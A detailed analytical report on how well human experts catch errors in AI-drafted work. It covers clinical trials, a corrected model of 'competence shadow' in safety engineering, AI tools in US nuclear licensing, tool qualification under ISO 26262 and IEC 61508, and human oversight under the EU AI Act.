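Access to a good model isn't enough to improve an expert's judgement. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians a language model in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

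In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reported better results from a more structured workflow. They customised GPT-4 to list its own diagnoses, compare them with the doctor's, and criticise both. One group of doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw the model's analysis and could revise. The 70 doctors in the trial scored as follows:

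| Workflow | Average score |
|---|---|
| Usual resources, no AI | 75% |
| AI first | 85% |
| Doctor first | 82% |

Both workflows helped, mostly by preventing the worst answers. This matters in safety work, where one bad analysis can outweigh many good ones. The two workflows didn't differ significantly overall, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 9 points.

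The model alone scored about as well as either group, or slightly better, and nobody had planted errors in its advice, so a doctor who relied on it would usually do well. The trial seems to contradict the case against draft-first review, but it can't show what would have happened with a model weaker than the doctors. For an unusual machine or plant, one would expect the model to be weaker than the experts.

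### The competence shadow

Siddique's theory concerns experts who start from an AI's draft. A safety engineer needs five kinds of competence: knowledge of the technology, knowledge of standards, experience of how systems fail in use, understanding of the setting, and judgement about risk. Siddique argues that language models are strong mainly on standards, and that engineers who read their drafts come to share their gaps. For example, a draft risk analysis for a robot that cares for elderly people at home may focus on mechanical failures and collisions. An engineer who reads it may never ask what happens when a resident with dementia doesn't understand the robot's warning signal.

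Siddique calls this narrowing the "competence shadow" and gives it four causes, each with a number between 0 and 1.

| Cause | What the number means | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Share of possible hazards the engineer can still think of after reading the draft | 0.8 |
| Attention | Share of her effort left for her own search after checking the draft | 0.3 |
| Confidence | Share of her own findings she keeps when the draft doesn't mention them | 0.7 |
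| Time pressure (γ) | Share of the normal time that management allows | 0.6 |

The first three multiply to give α = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. Let q_h be the share of real hazards that an engineer finds on her own with normal time, q_AI the share that the AI finds, and k the number of reviewers. The share in the final analysis after draft-first review is then

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × [1 − (1 − α × γ × q_h)^k].

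Suppose a machine has 100 real hazards, the AI finds 65 of them (q_AI = 0.65), and one engineer would find 85 on her own (q_h = 0.85). The draft omits 35 hazards. The engineer has a 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.086 chance of finding each of these, so she adds three. The final list has 68 hazards (Q = 0.68), 17 fewer than she would have found without the AI.

Siddique compares this with three other ways of dividing the work:

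- **Separate analysis:** several engineers and the AI work without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst then merges the lists. The paper gives this a score of 88%.
- **Engineer first:** an engineer completes her own analysis, then asks the AI for gaps. The score is 90%.
- **AI as a clerk:** engineers do all the safety reasoning, and the AI handles formatting and cross-references. The score is 84%.

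The conclusion is that firms should choose the workflow as carefully as the tool, and that assessors should qualify both. The idea is useful, but the current numbers can't support it.

### Checking the numbers

Siddique says that the values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Without any shadow, the model would give 95%. Framing lowers this to 89%, attention then lowers it to 72%, confidence to 70% and time pressure to 68%. More than half of the total loss comes from the value for attention, which is based on an estimate that engineers spend 70% of their effort on checking the draft.

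The printed threshold is wrong. The paper derives a condition for draft-first review with one engineer to do at least as well as the engineer alone:

q_AI ≥ q_h × (1 − α × γ) ÷ (1 − α × γ × q_h).

With the same values, this gives 0.85 × 0.899 ÷ 0.914 = 0.84. The paper gives 0.74, which would require α × γ to be about 0.5 instead of 0.1. The corrected threshold almost equals the engineer's 0.85, so under this condition a firm should let the AI draft first only if the AI finds nearly as many hazards as its engineer does. For a new machine, the firm doesn't know either number.

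A larger problem is that the comparison between ways of working uses different numbers of engineers. The 88% for separate analysis comes from three engineers plus the AI, while the 68% for draft-first review comes from one engineer. Separate analysis with one engineer gives 84%, and draft-first review with three would give 73%. Three engineers without AI also reach 88%, and by the paper's formula the AI adds only about 0.15 points to their result.

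The 90% figure for the engineer-first workflow leaves out time pressure, although the paper's definition of that workflow includes it. The table shows the formulas' results for one engineer when every workflow gets the same share of the normal time.

| Workflow, one engineer | Printed result | Full time | 85% of the time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 85% | 85% | 72% | 51% |
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 68% | 70% | 69% | 68% |
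| Separate analysis | 88% (three engineers) | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| Engineer first, then AI | 90% | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| AI as a clerk | 84% | 84% | 71% | 50% |

With full time, the engineer-first workflow is 20 points better than draft-first review. At 85% of the time, the gap is 12 points. The two break even at about 63% of the normal time, and at 60% draft-first review is barely ahead. Draft-first review hardly depends on time in this model because the engineer contributes so little to it.

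The right-hand column also changes how to read the headline result, which compares engineers with different amounts of time. The engineer who finds 85% has all the time she needs, while the one who reviews the draft has 60% of that time. With the same 60% and no AI, an engineer would find only 51%, less than she would find with the draft. According to Siddique, some vendors and consultants claim that AI cuts certification effort by 60 to 80%. If a firm cut its analysis time by that much, every workflow in the table would do worse than an engineer working alone with full time.

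These results rely on Siddique's assumption that an engineer with 60% of the time finds 60% as many hazards. That figure is probably too low, since people tend to find the obvious hazards first. If the engineer instead finds the same fraction of the remaining hazards each hour, then in 60% of the time an engineer working alone finds 68% of the hazards, draft-first review finds 71% and engineer-first review finds 78%. The break-even point falls to about 42% of the normal time, so engineer-first review usually still finds more hazards.

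The formulas would have other weaknesses even with better values. Only the formula for separate analysis subtracts points for blind spots that people and AI share, and this 12-point deduction makes that workflow look worse than the others. The draft-first formula assumes that the hazards the AI misses are no easier for the engineer to find than any others. But by Siddique's own account, AI lacks experience of real failures, so an experienced engineer may find those hazards fairly easily.

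The draft-first formula also assumes that reviewers never delete a real hazard, so its result can't fall below q_AI. But in the 2024 meta-analysis, when the AI was better than people alone, human-AI combinations did worse than the AI. If the engineer in the example wrongly deleted one in ten of the AI's real hazards, the final share would drop from 68% to about 61%.

The remaining hypothesis is reasonable and has some support. An engineer who reads a draft first will probably spend most of her effort on what it contains, as the programmers did, and can miss what it leaves out. The order of work matters most when the engineer knows more than the model and has time to use her knowledge. If the model is better than the expert, as in the doctors' trial, reading its analysis first may do no harm. The model's precise percentages are not a sound basis for choosing a workflow.

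### Deciding before seeing the draft

The most obvious remedy is to have the expert commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, but it does not protect experts completely. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the model's wrong one.

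However, answering first does leave a record. If an engineer saves her own hazard list before opening the draft, a colleague can later see which of her hazards are missing from the merged version and ask why. Without the list, the colleague couldn't tell that she had thought of a hazard and then talked herself out of it.

The model can also anchor on the expert. In the doctor-first group of Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors pasted their answers into the program along with the case. The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports that the model was told to complete its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration" of the doctor's input. But in a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses still appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model hadn't seen them.

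The engineer should give the model only the description of the machine, in a new session, and then compare its list with her own. If she pastes in her list and asks whether anything is missing, the model is more likely to repeat her view of the machine, and its agreement will look like confirmation. She can still ask for a critique of her list once she has the independent one.

Separate lists take more time than one draft, so a firm could reserve them for the parts of the analysis where omissions do the most damage, such as hazard identification. Draft-first review is much less risky for the wording of a requirement or a cross-reference to a standard, where an error is visible on the page.

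### Warnings, explanations and tests of the reviewer

A warning signal can help experts handle errors in the AI's text. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice.

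This gain is about half the 14-point loss in the earlier Pakistani trial, though the two trials used different models and participants. The traffic light also gave the physicians information about which cases were doubtful, so the gain doesn't prove that they became more critical in general. In a hazard analysis, such a light could mark a doubtful severity rating but not a hazard that the draft left out.

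The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from an AI that explained its answers, but the 2024 meta-analysis had found no significant effect. In a study of clinicians that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased AI advice lowered accuracy, and visual explanations didn't prevent this. *Trusting the Tool* reports, plausibly, that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task oneself. For example, an engineer can check "severity is slight because the rollers stop at a force of 50 newtons" by measuring the force, but "severity is slight because similar machines have a good record" gives her almost nothing to check.

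A firm could run the missing experiment itself. It could take a few finished analyses, remove two known hazards from each, change two ratings, and give the altered versions to engineers who haven't seen the originals. Another group would analyse the same machines from a blank page in the same number of hours. The first group's results would show how often reviewers catch each kind of error, and comparing the two groups would show whether having a draft helped. The firm would need to keep the altered copies separate from its real safety files.

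## AI-assisted documents and safety reviews in the US nuclear industry

US nuclear companies and their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), already depend on people to check AI output in their daily work. None of them appears to have published a test of how many errors those people catch.

The AI tools search documents, draft them, or help the NRC review them, rather than control reactors. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum's finding that two widely used products "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". The table summarises what the developers and agencies have made public, though they may keep fuller records internally.

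| Tool | Task | Who checks the output | Public record of the checks | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIVA, a search assistant for nuclear plants | Finding industry records and answering questions about them | The employee who asked | None | None |
| Gordian, a drafting tool from the company Everstar | Writing part of a licence application | One expert, in a trial | A short verdict | None |
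| SimplifAI, the NRC's internal chatbot | Helping staff review applications | NRC project managers and technical reviewers | None | None |

### NIVA and the search for old records

The company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, in August 2026, after developing it with three industry bodies. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two assistants. One answers questions using regulatory guides, standards and technical reports. The other searches accounts of past events by meaning as well as by keyword. An engineer with a leaking pump seal could find a report of the same leak at another plant, even if the report uses a different name for the seal.

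Each NIVA answer has citations that plant staff can check, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The citations help engineers catch misreported events, but not find relevant reports that the search missed. Keyword searches also miss reports, so NIVA may still be an improvement. To find out, someone would have to run both searches on the same questions and count the relevant reports each one missed.

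Plants tried the assistants for six months before the launch. Austin (2026) presented the pilot to the NRC in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, with a notice that all screenshots showed "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT". The notice is honest, but the presentation gives no accuracy figures. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*, the industry had no standard way to compare such tools, so Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory planned to build a benchmark. The benchmark would be more convincing if people outside Atomic Canyon wrote some of the questions.

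IEEE Spectrum reports that nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to adopt AI this year and that most have done so. That count appears to cover AI tools in general, including those from the start-up Nuclearn, so it doesn't show how many plants use NIVA.

Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, which Austin says would help write plans for degraded components. It wouldn't control the plant, since people would still carry out the plans, but its mistakes would matter more than an irrelevant report, which only wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time. An engineer who follows a bad plan might take the wrong pump out of service.

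Some critics worry about plant control itself. AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's head AI scientist, who objects to Department of Energy slides that in her view propose "the elimination of human intervention". Her objection is a good reason to examine those proposals closely, but it is not evidence against a search tool.

### A licence chapter written in a day

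The Department of Energy (2026) reported in March that Gordian had turned a preliminary safety analysis of a gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application. Gordian generated the 208 pages in one day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people. Experts had written the source documents. They also wrote the instructions for each step, including a rule to use only material that Gordian could cite, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026).

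An expert then checked the draft for accuracy, gaps, consistency and grammar, and judged it typical of a first version, or "Revision 0 document". The department has not published a list of the errors. It still plans to develop a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, and a scheme for grading Gordian's performance is in development.

The department's spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from normal operating ranges, although the department describes the tool's output as "computed and verified, not inferred". Suppose a reactor normally runs with its coolant at 700 to 750 °C and must never exceed 800 °C. If the draft gives 800 °C as the top of the normal range, operators could run the reactor without any margin. The number is in the source and the citation is correct, so a reviewer who only compares numbers would miss the error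 unless she also knew what each number is for.

Gordian also identified missing information in the source documents, which is useful. The NRC prescribes what an application must contain, so a missing item is easy to spot, as is an empty row in a HAZOP worksheet. Both checks miss hazards that nobody foresaw, because neither has an entry for them.

The one-day figure covers only the writing, and the department doesn't report how long its expert took to check the chapter. At ten minutes a page, checking would take one expert about 35 hours, and the whole job would still be far quicker than before. At an hour a page, checking would take five weeks.

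### SimplifAI in licensing reviews

The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* lists four uses of AI, two of which are deployed, SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot. SimplifAI came into use in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). An NRC official told FedScoop that the developers had adjusted it and were constantly getting feedback from users, but he didn't explain what the feedback had corrected.

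The most detailed public example is the review of power uprates, which are requests to run a plant at higher power than its licence allows. A review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 branches of the agency. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes two versions of SimplifAI for this work, each with selected documents and ready-made prompts.

SimplifAI's version for project managers summarises the plant and checks whether the application addresses the required elements. It can also sort the application's technical sections into three bins under the NRC's graded approach, which matches the depth of a review to the importance of the subject. If SimplifAI puts an important section in a bin for light review, engineers may spend too little time on it to find a problem. SimplifAI is prompted to give the reason and criterion for each choice, which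 is sensible because the project manager can then check them before the review starts.

The technical reviewers' version compares an application with earlier ones and with questions the NRC has asked before. It also extracts facts from the plant's existing licence and supplies templates for the evaluation. The NRC was still testing these prompts on current applications when Nakanishi gave the talk in September 2025. He says the tool must remain an aid with a "human in the loop", but gives no figures on how often reviewers corrected it.

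### Has AI cut months off the reviews?

In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was cutting months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). This is plausible because the reviews involve so much searching and comparing, but several other changes may also have shortened them.

The NRC was already reducing review times in 2025 without making its evaluations less thorough, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025). Staff now draft their safety evaluations early in a review, and the agency has lowered its estimates of review time and resources by at least 15%. A presidential order also gives the NRC 18 months to decide on applications to build and operate new reactors (Axios, *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing*,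 2025). The wider overhaul of licensing rules described in Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) was still a proposal in July, so it can't explain savings reported in June, but it will make later comparisons harder.

To isolate AI's contribution, the NRC could compare similar applications reviewed in the same period with and without SimplifAI. It would need to compare the number of missed problems as well as the review time. In September 2026, Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, gave three examples of success: an inspector who spends less time on administration, a reviewer who finds information faster, and a new employee who can draw on decades of institutional knowledge. She added that the agency must achieve these "without compromising the quality or independence of our regulatory decisions" (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid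 OCIO reorg, other changes*), but none of her examples measures quality or independence.

A faster review can be as good as a slower one. An engineer who saves a day of searching can use it for a difficult calculation, as long as her manager doesn't shorten the schedule by a day.

### Scarce staff and repetitive paperwork

One argument for these tools is the volume of paperwork. Plants have to document even minor problems, such as a crack in the sidewalk, and Atomic Canyon trained its search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. The company's founder, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios that he saw no way for the industry to reach its goals without generative AI (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026).

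He has a product to sell, but the staff shortage is real. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement. Those who leave take their experience with them, and a good search tool can help a new reviewer find how the agency handled a similar case in 1995.

The same shortage weakens the safeguard, because the experienced people the NRC is losing are also the best able to notice what an AI summary leaves out. The NRC could hire more of them, but GAO found that the agency hadn't yet used direct hiring or more flexible pay, two of the three staffing powers Congress gave it in 2024.

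### The critics' case against AI-written licensing documents

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, an AI Now Institute report, argue that the main purpose of licensing is to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, and that the tools' supporters misunderstand this. Writing the documents is a means to that end, so a company that generates them may obtain the documents without understanding the risks.

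This argument is strongest where AI writes the original safety analysis. It is weaker for the Gordian trial, in which experts had already done the analysis and the tool rewrote it for another agency. Even there, an engineer who rewrites the analysis by hand may notice that an assumption no longer holds.

Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that reviewers may miss subtle errors and omissions in convincing text because of automation bias. The experiments on doctors and programmers support this concern. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a NASA review in which Graydon and Lehman found no good evidence that language models can write safety arguments. The NASA researchers also warned that automation changes the human's role in a way that "might set the human up to fail".

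Other parts of the case are less convincing. Guerra and Khlaaf expect that proper checking would take longer than writing the documents without AI, and cite a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower. But that study didn't test document writing, and its tools are now more than a year old. They also contrast models' scores of under 50% on a factual quiz with the 95–99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. But those models answered from memory, while Gordian and SimplifAI look up information, and a quiz score isn't comparable with the reliability of safety equipment.

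The AI Now Institute has since called for a ban on AI in nuclear permitting. As written, the ban could also rule out a search tool that helps a regulator find an old accident report. A narrower rule could require applicants to show that named engineers understand each safety claim and can defend it without the AI tool.

Developers and officials usually reply that people remain in charge. The director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which helped train Atomic Canyon's models, told Axios that people perform the final validation. The Department of Energy describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". These replies identify who is responsible for the documents, but they don't address the concern about automation bias. To address it, the agencies would have to publish how many errors the experts find and how many they miss.

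### When applicant and regulator both use a model

An independent regulator is valuable because its engineers may notice what the applicant's engineers missed. If both sides use language models, their checks may fail in the same places. Suppose an application contains 100 errors and each side's check misses 10% of them. If the misses are unrelated, only one error gets past both. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, ten do. For cases in between, with a miss rate m on each side and a correlation ρ between the misses,

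share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, between five and six errors remain. The numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured ρ for nuclear licensing.

Some correlation is likely because both sides may use models from the same company, and even different models learn from much of the same text. Their tools also search the same archive. Gordian had access to the NRC's document database when it drafted the chapter, and SimplifAI helps reviewers compare an application with precedents. A draft modelled on past applications will tend to look normal beside them, even if it omits a hazard specific to a new kind of reactor.

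Applicants' own checking tools pose a further risk. The Department of Energy's team plans an AI agent that compares drafts with NRC guidance before submission. Applicants should fix their mistakes early, but if they revise a draft until the agent finds no more problems, a similar AI check at the NRC will add little. The NRC also took part in the Gordian experiment, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. This may help the developers understand what reviewers need, but it makes it more important that the agency test its own methods separately.

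Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, propose going further and letting the two sides' AI agents exchange questions and answers directly. They built a pilot and projected the savings:

| Process | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed current process | $89 million | 42 months |
| Each side uses AI separately | $54–74 million | 21 months |
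| The AI agents communicate directly | $21–44 million | 15 months |

Only the last option would meet the 18-month limit. In the slides *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) makes the saving look much larger by comparing a projected $28 million with the $500 million and seven years of an earlier application by the reactor company NuScale.

The proposal includes several safeguards. The system would log every message between the two sides, agents would have to trace binding technical claims to a source, and a named person would have to sign any legally binding act, such as a formal question to the applicant. Dave and colleagues recognise that "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination", meaning that a secure log can still contain false claims.

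A signature shows that someone approved a message, but she may not have checked it. If neither agent mentions a hazard, the log will contain no message about it to review.

Dave and colleagues also seem to overestimate how much of the exchange is routine. They used a language model to classify 1,236 licensing documents, and found that 95% had no "blocking issue", such as a wait for NRC guidance or a supplier's data. They treat this 95% as the main opportunity for automation, but a document without such delays can still concern a difficult safety question. Most of the documents were answers to NRC questions, and those questions usually led the applicant to supply an analysis or revise a section.

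Human experts already share blind spots, and AI can add more when both the applicant and the NRC use it. The NRC can reduce this added overlap by having reviewers write down their own concerns before they open SimplifAI's comparison. It could also use a different model from the applicant's, if applicants disclose which one they used, and it has been testing models from both OpenAI and Google. However, changing the model won't help with a hazard that is missing from the shared archive.

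The agency could also estimate the overlap directly by planting errors and omissions in an old application, having an applicant's team and the agency's reviewers check it with their usual tools, and counting how many both groups miss.

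## How standards and EU law treat a tool whose output a person checks

The catch rate that the NRC could measure also matters in the car industry. Under part 8 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, a company estimates the rate as high, medium or low. The more confident the company is that its process will catch a software tool's errors, the less evidence it needs about the tool itself before relying on it.

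### How ISO 26262 rates a tool

The company rates the tool for a specific use. It first rates tool impact (TI), which is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to reveal one, and TI1 otherwise. Most tools are TI2, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*.

The company then estimates tool error detection (TD), its confidence that the surrounding process will prevent or detect the error. The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL) (itemis, *Tool Qualification*).

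| | Detection likely (TD1) | Detection moderately likely (TD2) | Detection unlikely (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on safety (TI1) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Possible effect on safety (TI2) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is confusing, because a higher level means the tool needs more evidence behind it. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the company must qualify it using one or more of four methods: a documented record of successful use, an assessment of how the supplier developed it, tests of the tool, or proof that the supplier followed a safety standard.

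This arrangement works well for a program that turns a diagram into code. Engineers can run the code and the diagram on the same inputs and compare the results, which will reveal many translation errors even if the engineers are tired. When a language model writes a hazard list, finding the errors depends on what a person notices while reading it.

A company can legitimately reach TCL1 by adding checks, but Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* calls it a misconception that every tool should be TCL1 under the standard. Qualifying a tool costs far more than writing that an expert reviews its output, so a company has a strong incentive to overestimate how reliably its reviewers catch errors.

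### One hazard list, two ratings

Suppose a car-parts maker asks a model to list the hazards of a motorised tailgate. A missing hazard could lead to a missing safety requirement, so the tool impact is TI2.

The company first assumes that reviewers will catch the model's errors, because its safety plan requires two experienced engineers to review every list. This assumption gives TD1 and therefore TCL1. The company can then use the model without testing it, based only on its confidence in the two engineers.

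An assessor then asks which errors the engineers would catch.

| Possible error | How a reviewer could notice it | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list includes a leak from a hydraulic pump that the tailgate doesn't have | Compare the entry with the parts list | TD1 | TCL1 |
| The list rates a crushed hand as a slight injury | Compare the rating with one made independently | TD2 | TCL2 |
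| The list omits the tailgate opening on a motorway | Repeat the hazard search | TD3 | TCL3 |

The ratings in this example are judgements, but the omission should determine the result, because a tool needs qualification if it can make even one dangerous error that is unlikely to be detected. The software supplier Reactive Systems reasoned this way about its own testing tool, Reactis. Its *Tool Classification* lists the tool's possible malfunctions and finds that most uses have at least one that is unlikely to be detected, so the company generally rates Reactis TCL3.

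ISO 26262 sets no percentage for "high" detection (TD1). If the model omits six hazards per project and reviewers find 90% of them, six of the 60 omissions will remain after ten projects. If reviewers find 30%, 42 will remain. A company could write "TD1" in both cases unless someone asks for data. The experiments on doctors and programmers give no reason to assume that reviewers find 90%.

A model classified at TCL3 is hard to qualify. A record of successful use loses value when the supplier releases a new version. A customer who rents a model usually can't inspect how the supplier trained it, and a general-purpose chatbot wasn't developed under a vehicle safety standard. The remaining option is testing, which needs reference lists of hazards that may be incomplete.

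The standard's recommendations also create a circular dependency. As itemis notes, how strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the function's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). But the ASIL comes from the same hazard analysis that the model is helping to write. If the model rates a hazard too low, the model will also seem to need less qualification. A cautious company would therefore qualify the model as if the function were rated ASIL D.

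Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* lists misleading output in quantitative safety analysis as one risk of an unqualified tool. But a number from a calculator is easier to test than an open-ended list of hazards, because the tester knows the correct result in advance.

### Tool classes for producing software

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts the tools that engineers use during development by their effect on software:

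- **T1:** the output can't contribute to the executable code of the safety system. A text editor is an example.
- **T2:** the tool helps with testing or verification, so it can miss a defect but can't create one in the code. An example is a program that measures test coverage.
- **T3:** the output can contribute to the code directly or indirectly. A compiler is an example.

A hazard-analysis assistant doesn't fit well into any of these classes. It writes no code, and the standard's examples of T1 include requirements tools that don't generate code. But a hazard list leads to safety requirements, which lead to code, so one could also argue that the assistant contributes indirectly to the code and belongs in T3.

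Classifying the tool as T1 brings almost no demands, although a hazard it omits could leave the safety system without a function it needs. Classifying it as T3 requires evidence that it conforms to its specification. Engineers can specify what a compiler must do with each instruction, but no one can fully test whether a tool meets the specification "list every hazard of this machine".

IEC 61508 doesn't use the detection of a tool's errors to choose its class, so expert review can't turn a T3 tool into a T1 tool. Under ISO 26262, expert review can move a tool from TCL3 to TCL1. This difference makes the IEC scheme harder to manipulate, but the scheme doesn't specify how good the review has to be.

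### Newer standards on AI and machinery

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series in preparation, covers AI and functional safety more generally. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* includes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI that engineers use to design, develop and verify safety functions. A hazard-analysis assistant is closest to the last of these. But engineers look for hazards before they know which safety functions to design, so unless the series mentions hazard analysis explicitly, it will be unclear whether it covers such an assistant.

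ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, already describes methods and risk factors for the same three uses. The important addition in the new series is a part that sets requirements, which ISO/IEC registered as a project in May 2024. Another part gives guidance and a third gives examples. The series was still unfinished on 11 April 2026, when the comment period for the committee draft of the examples closed, according to ISO/IEC's project record.

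The October 2025 draft revision of ISO 12100, the machine safety standard behind the dough sheeter analysis, also mentions AI. It adds "self-evolving behaviour" to the section on identifying hazards, rewrites the section on software, and adds sections on remote updates and cybersecurity. If a sheeter had a camera that kept learning to recognise hands, the analyst would have to consider how its behaviour could change after the sale. None of the main changes ISO lists concerns the use of AI to write the analysis.

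### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act has a rule on human oversight, Article 14, which applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system and its risks, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
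- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

A law that names automation bias is unusual and welcome, but being aware of the bias doesn't ensure good performance. Faulty advice misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial even though they had trained in evaluating AI output critically.

The list also suits wrong output better than missing output, because an engineer can't override something the model left out. An omission could count as a malfunction that she must be able to notice. A provider would then have to design for it, for example by withholding the model's list until she has saved her own. Article 14 doesn't prescribe any such measure.

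Detailed technical standards may eventually help. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI has appeared, and it covers quality management. The others are still in development and would give companies a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

### Is a risk-analysis assistant high-risk?

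Iyenghar presents the expert review of ChatGPT's answers as fitting the AI Act, but Article 14 binds the provider of such an assistant only if the assistant is high-risk, which it probably isn't.

An AI system can become high-risk through product safety law or through a list of sensitive uses. Product safety law makes a system high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and only if that product requires assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a safety component as something that is, or is meant to be, part of the product. A camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell qualifies, but an assistant that drafts the robot's risk analysis in an office is not part of the robot.

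The best argument that a risk-analysis assistant is a safety component rests on the consequences of an error. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with a new paragraph under which AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components". An assistant that omits a crushing hazard could endanger someone, and the Commission's draft counts false negatives as failures.

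However, this reading has a serious weakness, because the amended definition still begins with "a component of a product or of an AI system". The new paragraph also follows an exemption for convenience and efficiency functions, so it is most naturally read as limiting that exemption. The Commission gives the example of an AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The AI's purpose is efficiency, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Unlike the risk-analysis assistant, this AI controls the appliance while people are using it.

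The list of sensitive uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that the draft guidelines exclude systems that only inform or support people. For example, an AI pressure sensor in a water system is high-risk, but a predictive maintenance tool for a gas pipeline isn't if separate safety systems keep working. A HAZOP assistant at a gas company would therefore probably be excluded too.

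The answer could change if a company used the assistant for another purpose. If a machine builder connected the same model to the sheeter's controls and let it set the maximum roller speed after each risk analysis, the model could be a safety component. The European Commission warns that a company can take on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

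The guidelines are a non-binding draft from May 2026, before the EU adopted the amended definition. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The final version of the guidelines is planned for the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Adding a sentence on tools used only during design would make the guidelines more useful.

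Even if the assistant isn't high-risk, a firm that uses it must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus softened this duty, so the firm doesn't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. A short course on hallucination could be enough, even if nobody tests whether the engineers can find an omitted hazard.

The law will therefore require effective human oversight of some AI systems that stop the rollers, but probably not of an AI system that helps decide whether the rollers on the same machine need a stop. This difference is defensible if the manufacturer's other duties ensure a good risk analysis, so those duties matter more here than Article 14.

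### The dates now in force

The Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date for machinery comes from a legislative overview by AREA (2026), a refrigeration and air-conditioning association.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 |
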